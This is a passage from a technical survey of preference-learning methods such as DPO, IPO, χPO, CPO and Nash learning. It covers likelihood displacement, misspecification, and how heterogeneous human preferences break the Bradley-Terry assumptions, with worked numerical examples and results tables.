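The large gain in motion quality suggests that the model learned something from the edited videos that it didn't learn from fine-tuning alone. But the study didn't test a loss with the KL terms, so it provides no evidence about whether removing Z(s) in this way helps.

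## What fitting the log-ratio model leaves undetermined

Subtracting one implicit reward from another removes Z(x), but it also removes any change that affects both outputs equally. The DPO loss therefore determines how likely the winner is relative to the loser, but not how likely the two are together. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) show this by multiplying both probabilities by the same number M:

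log [M π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [M π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] = log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

The term log M appears twice on the left and cancels.

In the three-response example, one DPO update on a label preferring C to B gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.494, 0.180 and 0.326. Dividing the probabilities of B and C by ten and giving the rest to A changes the three to 0.949, 0.018 and 0.033. The loss on the pair is still 0.313, although the policy now produces A, the worst response, 95% of the time.

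Comparisons involving A would rule this out. But a preference dataset usually has two outputs per prompt, so almost none of the model's other possible outputs appear in any comparison.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The probabilities of both the preferred and the dispreferred outputs often fall during DPO training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred outputs' log-probabilities "likelihood displacement".

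Such a fall can be correct. B is better than A, but C is better than both, so the optimal policy lowers B's probability from 0.3 to 0.292 at β = 1 and to 0.00007 at β = 0.1. The fall does harm when the probability goes to outputs worse than the preferred one.

A language model computes a token's logit by taking the dot product of that token's vector and a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. A change in the hidden state that favours one token also changes the logits of all the others. Training on a single pair therefore doesn't always raise the winner's probability, as it would if every response had its own adjustable logit.

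Suppose each token's vector is a single number that measures agreement: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The model starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and a judge prefers "No" to "Never". The value for "No" minus the value for "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden state towards agreement. A step of size 1 changes the three logits by 1, −1 and −2, and the probabilities become 0.47, 0.51 and 0.02. The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 8 to about 22, as the loss requires, but the probability of "No" has fallen from 0.8 to 0.51 and that of "Yes" has risen from 0.1 to 0.47.

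Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it, and each answer was one token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred, other token | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
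|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, it often went to tokens that mean the opposite. Earlier explanations included limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples and interactions between tokens in long answers. These can explain little when there is only a single prompt with one-token answers.

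For longer answers, the hidden states matter as well. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states along each answer, giving a vector H_w for the winner and H_l for the loser, and define a similarity score, CHES:

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

Their theory predicts more displacement when this score is high. To test this, they trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs, ranging from low to high scores. The preferred answers' log-probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the answers and the similarity of their final hidden states, did not predict displacement.

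### A safety model that refuses less

Displacement can defeat the purpose of training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety test, and used another model to label each answer as a refusal or not. They treated refusals as the preferred answers and used a reward model to break ties.

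After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The models already refused most of these requests, so for over 70% of the prompts the preference was only between two ways of refusing. Choosing the preferred refusal at random in those pairs gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals didn't cause the drop.

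Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rates. Adding a fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers also prevented it, but raised the rates less. DPO on different answers, drawn from various models and labelled by humans, caused no displacement. These results support using pairs whose answers clearly differ, at least for safety training. DPO often improves general chat ability even when the preferred answers become less likely, and Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless for general chat.

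*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains displacement through the policy ratios of all possible outputs, rescaled to add up to one. If a few outputs have most of the total, training concentrates the policy on them. If the total is spread over many outputs, training flattens the policy, and answers that were already likely lose probability. The paper finds that instruction-following datasets usually have the spread-out pattern, which seems to help with general instructions, while the concentrated pattern seems to help with factual questions. This account is less informative about which pairs cause the harm, but it fits the observation that displacement and better chat performance can occur together.

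### One label per pair

With one label per pair, the margin can grow without limit even when judges disagree. Suppose judges prefer y to y′ 80% of the time. Three independent judges will all choose the same response 52% of the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement. When every label for a pair favors the same response, the best-fitting probability for that response is 1, which the Bradley-Terry model can reach only with an infinite gap in rewards.

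Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty stops working when the gap is infinite, because the optimal policy then gives y′ zero probability whatever the value of β.

The same labels would also give a separate reward model infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues argue that, in practice, developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still matters in the second stage. DPO skips the separate reward model, which, according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), removes a source of regularisation. Developers can stop DPO early, but then the stopping time partly determines the policy.

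### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues start from a more general objective. Let y come from the policy in training and y′ from the policy μ that wrote the data. Choose an increasing function Ψ and maximise

average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

If Ψ is the log odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then Ψ(P(y beats y′)) = r(y) − r(y′), and the objective has the same optimum as the usual objective. But log odds have no upper limit. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.996 increases Ψ about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.73.

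Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the probability itself, Ψ(q) = q. An output's reward is then its win rate w(y) against the outputs of μ, which always lies between 0 and 1. The optimal policy has the usual form with w as the reward, so for any two outputs

log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − log [π*(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] = [w(y) − w(y′)] / β

The normaliser has cancelled again, and the gap can't exceed 1/β.

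The dataset contains labels rather than win rates. Azar and colleagues prove that fitting the gap to I/β has the same solution, where I is 1 if the first output won and 0 if it lost. This works when both outputs come from μ and each pair counts once in each order. Let g be the winner's log policy ratio minus the loser's. With the winner first, the squared error is (g − 1/β)². With the loser first, it is g². The average of the two is (g − 1/(2β))² plus a constant, which gives

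IPO loss = [g − 1/(2β)]²

At β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, so training stops raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's once that ratio has grown by a factor of about 148. If a share p of the labels on an isolated pair favours one output, the best gap is (2p − 1)/(2β), which is finite even when p = 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO partly because a bounded preference can't overwhelm the KL penalty, as an unbounded implicit reward can. IPO also doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model.

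IPO still controls only the gap. As Jiang and colleagues note, multiplying both probabilities by M also leaves its loss unchanged, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with both IPO and DPO. Jiang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a loss that keeps the text used to train the reference policy likely. This maintains the probability of outputs outside the pairs, but the developer must have that text.

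### Changing the divergence

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) changes the penalty instead. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in rewards learned from limited data. They add a chi-squared penalty, which in the notation used for the Kimi objective gives

average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref) − (β/2) χ²(π‖π_ref)

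Write ρ for an output's policy ratio. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective, so the reward minus the marginal penalty must be the same for every output:

r(x,y) = β (ρ + log ρ) + c(x)

Here c(x) replaces V(x) and cancels in the same way, because it depends only on the prompt. DPO therefore needs only a one-line code change, from log ρ to ρ + log ρ. The log term is still useful because, with a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some outputs zero probability, and the equation then fails for those outputs.

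With the new link, large ratios require much larger differences in reward. For an output to become 100 times as likely, its reward must be 103.6β higher than that of an output whose probability stays the same, compared with 4.6β higher under the KL penalty alone. In the three-response example at β = 1, the optimal policy is 0.326, 0.335 and 0.339, compared with 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 under the KL penalty alone. Both policies give a probability of 0.73 that C beats B.

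The link also removes the exact scale invariance. After the DPO update on C and B, their ratios are 1.63 and 0.60, and the χPO margin is 2.03. Dividing both probabilities by ten reduces the margin to 1.10 and raises the loss from 0.12 to 0.29. But once both ratios are close to zero, the log terms dominate, and scaling both probabilities by the same factor again barely changes the loss. χPO therefore discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out.

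Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to do nearly as well as a target policy depends on that policy's coverage number. This is the average of ρ over the outputs that the policy writes, and it equals 1 + χ². The policy that always writes C has a coverage number of 5, while one that always writes an output with a reference probability of one in a million has a coverage number of a million. Results for DPO and PPO with simple linear policies depend instead on the worst coverage among the policies that training could produce.

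The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards and pairs sampled from the reference policy, and it is weak if every good policy has poor coverage. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee for general preferences, though a self-play version of χPO achieves a weaker one. They also show that adding a fine-tuning loss to DPO, the remedy that partly worked in the safety experiment, doesn't give the guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, and for language models it isn't.

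### Does equivalence depend on the reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that DPO and reward-based training have the same objective only if the reference policy is good enough. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the two-stage procedure.) Their condition is that, for every pair in the data,

log [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] > −[r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)] / β

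This is the same as requiring the optimal policy to write the preferred output more often than the other one.

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred output a probability of 0.01 and the other output 0.5, the reward gap is 1, and β = 1. The left side of the condition is −3.91 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the preferred output by e, from 1:50 to about 1:18, so the worse output is still far more likely.

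But the Bradley-Terry identity still holds. The odds have risen by a factor of e, so the implicit rewards differ by 1, and the formula gives a probability of σ(1) = 0.73 that judges choose the preferred output, which matches the rewards. The derivation of DPO does not assume that π* ranks the outputs as judges do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution holds in either case, and say the condition is needed for the two objectives to be equivalent.

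In their proof of that claim, they change π* to make the winner slightly more likely relative to the loser, which lowers the DPO loss. This step works for any reference policy, whether or not it meets the condition, because the proof includes only labels in which the preferred output wins. If the labels favoured each output in the proportions that the rewards imply, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 1, and the same change would raise it. The other half of the proof, which shows that the condition is sufficient, does assume labels in these proportions. The equivalence therefore fails because of the overfitting that Azar and colleagues described. They also prove that, when the Bradley-Terry model holds and labels follow it, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, with no such condition on the reference.

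It is still true that a low DPO loss doesn't mean the policy writes preferred outputs more often than rejected ones. Success at RLHF doesn't mean this either, since both methods have the same optimal policy π*. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes the related argument that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference's log odds for the winner are below −1/(2β). In the example at β = 1, IPO would raise the log odds only from −3.91 to −3.41. A smaller β solves the problem in principle. For RLHF, the ranking becomes correct once β is below 1/3.91, or about 0.26.

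It is less clear that developers should want this ranking for whole answers, because a long answer usually has a lower total probability than a short one, however good it is. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in a chat dataset violated their condition, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1. The reference's log odds had a standard deviation of 46.7, and differences in length probably explain much of that. The average reward gap was only 0.20 after dividing by β, or 0.02 before. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.02 would mean that judges choose the winner just 50.5% of the time, so the rewards were probably not on that scale.

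### The proposed remedy

Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for making winners more likely than losers. Their method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), then subtracts a margin m from the difference between the implicit rewards:

m = γ [1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The exact formula uses the optimal policy's probabilities here, and CPO replaces them with the reference's. At γ = 0.25, the margin in the example is 0.25 × (100 + 2) = 25.5, enough to reverse the ranking. But for a whole answer of 500 tokens, the printed formula gives an enormous margin, so the experiments presumably used probabilities on another scale, such as an average per token.

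They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same data with several methods. Win rates, in percent, were:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.5 | 19.2 |
| IPO | 20.4 | 26.9 |
| DPO | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 25.9 | 30.0 |
| CPO | 26.6 | 32.6 |

CPO's lead is small on AlpacaEval 2 and larger on Arena-Hard, where the 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 points. Despite its finite target, IPO didn't beat DPO on either test.

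The advantage was much bigger with a bad reference. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the result as both the starting point and the reference for training on the rest. DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. (A newer judge model scored these runs, so they aren't comparable with the table.)

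One possible reason is that DPO reduces its weight on a badly ranked pair before the ranking has been corrected. In the example at β = 1, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.02 by the time the two outputs are equally likely. A margin keeps the weight high for longer. Raising every negative reference log odds to zero also removes the allowance DPO makes for a bad reference, but it gave a win rate of only 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO with the normal reference and the same judge. CPO's gains therefore probably come from the size or shape of its margin, not simply from correcting negative values.

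### When no available policy fits

All these arguments assume that the network can represent π*. If it can't, the model is misspecified, meaning that none of its possible settings matches the process that produced the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that the result then depends on which pairs the developer collected.

DPO provably picks the available policy whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by the number of comparisons of each pair. If an available policy matches the true preferences exactly, the weights don't matter. Otherwise, DPO sacrifices fit on rarely compared pairs to fit frequently compared ones more closely.

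Their example has three responses with the same reward gaps as A, B and C, but a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third. The network has a single adjustable number, θ, which multiplies B's odds against A by exp(θ) and C's by exp(−θ). It can therefore make C more likely only by making B less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between B and A, DPO learns that B is better and raises θ, which lowers the probability of C, the best response. At β = 1, with unlimited labels that follow the true rewards, the policies are:

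| Training | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons B against A | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.314 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.245 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO has reversed the order of B and C and made the policy worse than the reference, even though the data included every pair, with labels in the correct proportions. RLHF can't lower the average reward below the reference policy's if its rewards are correct, because it can always keep the reference policy. A separate reward model with enough freedom would learn the correct rewards here, since it can fit the rare pairs as well as the common ones.

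AuxDPO, the remedy Gopalan and colleagues propose, gives the implicit rewards some of that freedom. During training, it adds adjustable numbers to them, but only in directions that wouldn't change the RLHF solution when β is large. In the example, this means adding the same number a to the rewards of B and C. The best fit then has a = 1.5 and θ = −0.5/β, which matches every true reward gap and moves probability towards C. For large β, this θ is also the RLHF solution.

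Gopalan and colleagues report that language models trained with AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than those trained with DPO. Their theory relies on a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference, but developers often use small values. The example proves that DPO can fail with perfect labels, but its model has a single adjustable number and is much more constrained than a network with billions of weights. How often misspecification causes such reversals in practice is unknown.

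## Whether people's preferences follow the model

Even with unlimited comparisons and a network that can represent every policy, DPO's formula is right only if the people judging answers choose between them as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

### What the formulas assume about judges

Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce give each output a single score that applies to every judge. Suppose half the judges are beginners who prefer a plain explanation to a technical one 95% of the time, and half are experts with the opposite preference. The pooled result is an even split, so both explanations get the same score, even though each group strongly prefers one of them.

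Scores also rule out cycles, but three judges with consistent rankings can produce one together. If one judge ranks the outputs story, poem, joke, another ranks them poem, joke, story, and the third ranks them joke, story, poem, then two out of three prefer the story to the poem, the poem to the joke, and the joke to the story. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

In Plackett-Luce, the odds between two outputs don't depend on what else is on the list. Suppose judges split evenly between the poem and the joke, and a developer adds a near-copy of the joke. The model then predicts a third of the votes for each text. More plausibly, the poem would keep its half and the two jokes would share the rest, so the poem's odds against the original joke would rise from even to 2 to 1.

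The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of choosing one output over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Suppose judges split evenly between two essays on different subjects, and someone then corrects a typo in one of them. Judges might prefer the corrected version to the original 99% of the time, yet still split almost evenly between it and the other essay. Because Bradley-Terry odds multiply, the model predicts that the corrected version also beats the other essay 99% of the time.

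### Two groups with opposite preferences

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each group of judges follows Bradley-Terry but the combined group does not. Half the judges give responses D, E and F rewards of 6, 1 and 4. The other half give them 3, 9 and 4.

| | First group | Second group | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
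| D beats F | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.575 |
| F beats E | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.480 |
| D beats E | 0.993 | 0.002 | 0.498 |

The pooled odds of preferring D to F are 1.35, and those of preferring F to E are 0.92. If a single set of scores fitted, the odds of preferring D to E would be the product, 1.25, or a probability of 0.55. The pooled probability is 0.498, so no single set of scores reproduces all three numbers. Majorities still rank E above D above F, so there is no Condorcet cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes such preferences as transitive with a cyclic component.

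DPO still produces scores, but they depend on which pairs developers collect. If developers sample D and E equally often and F makes up 2% of the sampled responses, E gets a higher score than D. If F makes up 4%, D gets the higher score. The average rewards for D, E and F are 4.5, 5 and 4 however the responses are sampled, so E should always get the highest score if the aim is to maximise the average reward.

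### Fitted scores follow Borda counts

The Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, explains this sensitivity. Suppose developers draw both responses in each pair from a distribution μ. An output's Borda count is then its average win rate:

Borda(y) = Σ_y′ μ(y′) P(y beats y′)

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that links it to the Bradley-Terry fit. Where the average loss is lowest, its slope with respect to every score s(y) is zero, which gives

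Borda(y) = Σ_y′ μ(y′) σ(s(y) − s(y′))

The fitted scores reproduce each output's average win rate, or Borda count, even when they mispredict individual pairs. The model computes this rate with the same increasing function of s(y) for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count always gets a higher score. This result doesn't assume that judges follow Bradley-Terry, but it requires that each output's score can be set independently.

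Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) for any "hidden context", meaning information that affects the judges but isn't in the reward model's input. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's policy ratios follow the same order. If D, E and F are sampled equally often, and a comparison between identical responses counts as half a win, their Borda counts are 0.524, 0.507 and 0.468. D ranks first, although E has the highest average reward and a majority prefers it to each of the others.

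Borda counts tend to favour compromises. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three equal groups judge summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The pooled judges prefer a medium summary to either alternative 50.3% of the time. At β = 0.1, DPO therefore raises the odds of a medium summary against a long one by about 14%, while the optimal policy for the average reward would divide them by 28. These pooled probabilities fit Bradley-Terry exactly, so a test of fit wouldn't reveal the problem.

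Discounting strong preferences can do harm, but it isn't always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. But they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They prove that the two orders agree if the judges' deviations from the average reward are independent and have the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every output.

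### What anonymous labels leave out

More anonymous comparisons don't solve the problem. An even split can mean that everyone is indifferent or that two groups strongly disagree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from such data. If developers record which labels came from the same person, they can estimate how much the reward gap varies between people and correct DPO's formula:

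average of σ(gap) ≈ σ(mean gap) + ½ σ″(mean gap) × variance of the gap

If every group labels every pair, an exact method is to use only the pairs on which all groups agree. With m groups that follow Bradley-Terry, the probability that they all chose y₁, given that they agree, is σ(m × mean gap). For E against D, the mean gap is 0.5 and m is 2, so E wins σ(1), or 73%, of the unanimous judgements. However, the two groups agree on this pair only 0.9% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any direct loss of this kind that finds the right policy must discard all disagreements.

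Researchers tested the method on chat data with three simulated groups who preferred long, short or medium-length text. DPO's implicit rewards agreed with the true average reward on 67.4% of test pairs after training on mixed labels and 71.7% after training on unanimous labels. For a separate reward model, the figures were 89.6% and 93.9%. The unanimous dataset needed more judgements because the researchers redrew the labels for each pair until the groups agreed.

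Other forms of feedback may be easier to collect. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person or choices of the best of three are enough to identify the groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also discusses methods that infer the groups during training and fit a policy to each.

### Cycles, disagreement and prediction in real data

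Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested Bradley-Terry on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. They added variables that shouldn't improve predictions if Bradley-Terry is correct. Predictions did improve, and the test rejected Bradley-Terry on every dataset, with p = 0.001 for Chatbot Arena. With so many votes, however, the test can detect even a small departure from Bradley-Terry.

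Most preference datasets have too few comparisons per prompt to show cycles in people's judgements of model outputs. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) studied elections and ratings of jokes instead. In the strongest cycle of its fitted model, each item beat the next with probability at least 0.59. Many departures from a single scale involved no cycle.

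There are more figures for AI judges, which now label much of the data. A judge who chose at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a rate of 10.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports rates from 4.7% to 15.3% for three models that judged long answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that cycles become rarer as models become more capable, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models. Some cycles come from a bias towards the answer in a particular position, and the trend is weaker without the most biased models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles as a mixture of several consistent orderings within one model, like the three judges of the story, poem and joke.

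Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that under a general model of random rankings, a Condorcet cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. With three judges and completely random rankings, a given triple of responses forms a cycle only one time in 18, but 100 responses contain 161,700 triples. The theorem concerns only whether any cycle exists, not how many of the pairs in a dataset a set of scores would get wrong.

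Disagreement between people may matter more than cycles in their preferences. Shirali and colleagues estimated group rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 20% of the questions, sampling the answer options unevenly could change the options' Borda order, and for 9% it could change the top option. In half of the sensitive questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. These figures rely on rewards inferred from survey answers because nobody compared the options in pairs.

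Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how well reward models predict people's choices in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, where some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels correctly predicted 72.6% of held-out helpfulness labels, and one trained on both kinds predicted 68.2%. The combined model also scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into unsafe behaviour, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. No model can predict every choice when people disagree, as they often did about the summaries in the DPO experiments.

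### Can people learn to follow a preference model?

When people choose between segments of behaviour, we also need to know which quantity they compare. Knox and colleagues report that an earlier study by some of them found that regret explained a set of human choices better than partial return did.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people choose instead of changing the preference model. They taught people the scoring rules of a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid, then asked them to choose between pairs of paths. The table shows whether each intervention moved people's choices towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

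| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity beside each path | 39–43 | yes | yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | yes | no |
| Change only the question | 9 | slightly | no clear effect |

The questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. In the second game, the control group's choices already fitted regret better than the trained group's choices fitted partial return, which left less room for improvement.

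Most of the interventions also improved the learned rewards, but teaching partial return in the original game made them worse. When the researchers added random tunnels to the game, rewording the question had no significant effect on how well people's preferences fit the intended models. So people can learn to follow a preference model, at least in a simple game with known rewards, but rewording the question isn't a reliable way to make them follow it.

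### Modelling each pair directly

Developers can also drop scores and have a network predict the probability that one output beats another. A simple version gives every output two numbers, u and v:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(u₁v₂ − u₂v₁)

If v is 1 for every output, this is the Bradley-Terry model with u as the score. But if we treat (u, v) as a point on a plane and space three outputs evenly around a circle centred on the origin, each beats the next with the same probability. With a radius of 0.89, that probability is 2/3, which reproduces the cycle of story, poem and joke.

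A model that gives each output two numbers can't represent a cycle of three outputs together with a fourth that beats them all, because each output beats only those in the half-circle after it, and three outputs in a half-circle can't form a cycle. Consistent with this, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) found that a two-dimensional version of the general preference model from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) failed to learn the cyclic part of such data. A model with separate transitive and cyclic parts learned faster and reached a higher final accuracy. The cycles in both papers were artificial, made for example by comparing one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness, so these tests show what the models can represent rather than how people judge.

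Without scores, "best" has to be defined another way. Nash learning from human feedback and SPPO both aim for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example with the story, poem and joke, that policy writes each one a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, the policy mixes responses if and only if no single response beats every other by a majority. In the example with two groups, E beats both other responses, so the policy always writes E.

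Halpern and colleagues describe the version with a KL penalty, in which two policies compete and each is penalized for diverging from the reference. At equilibrium, each policy is the best reply to the other, so it has the usual form, with an output's win rate against π* as the reward. Z(x) still cancels when two answers are compared, but π* now appears on both sides of the formula, so training usually approaches it through repeated self-play. SPPO also uses repeated self-play, but without a fixed reference.

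Nash learning also has a better worst case than reward learning. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and judges follow σ(η × gap). Halpern and colleagues report that, for large η and no KL penalty, the best possible average reward can be at least about η times what reward learning achieves. For Nash learning the factor is at most about η/2, and no method can guarantee better from anonymous comparisons. The methods may compare differently on typical data, which these bounds don't cover. Nash learning can, however, depend on tiny majorities. E beats D only 50.2% of the time, so a slight change among the judges would switch the policy from always writing E to always writing D.

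### When a false model is good enough

A model that is wrong in detail can still predict better than a more flexible one. Tang and colleagues compared Elo, which updates Bradley-Terry scores after each game, with a model that gives each player several numbers and one that estimates every pair separately. The table shows the average prediction loss, where lower is better and predicting 50% every time gives 0.693.

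| Dataset | Elo | Several numbers per player | Every pair separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| StarCraft | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

The total loss is the loss of the best possible fit plus the loss added by learning that fit from limited data. More flexible models reduce the first part but increase the second. They did best on Hearthstone, a card game whose dataset has only 27 types of deck and about 4,600 games for each. Chatbot Arena has even more votes per model, yet Elo did as well as the others, which suggests that preferences there depart only slightly from Bradley-Terry. The "players" in Chatbot Arena are whole language models, whereas in training data they are single answers that may each appear only once, which strengthens the case for a simple formula.

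Tang and colleagues also show when the fitted order is correct. If every pair is equally likely to be compared, the scores rank outputs by average win rate, as in the Borda result. That order is right if a better output wins at least as often as a worse one against every other output. The example with two groups breaks this condition, because E beats D but D wins more often than E against F. If some pairs are compared more often than others, the order can be wrong even when the condition holds.

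Training also depends on the sizes of the reward gaps, because the optimal policy divides them by β. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 in a reward gap changes the relative probability of two answers by a factor of about 148, even if the rewards put the answers in the right order.
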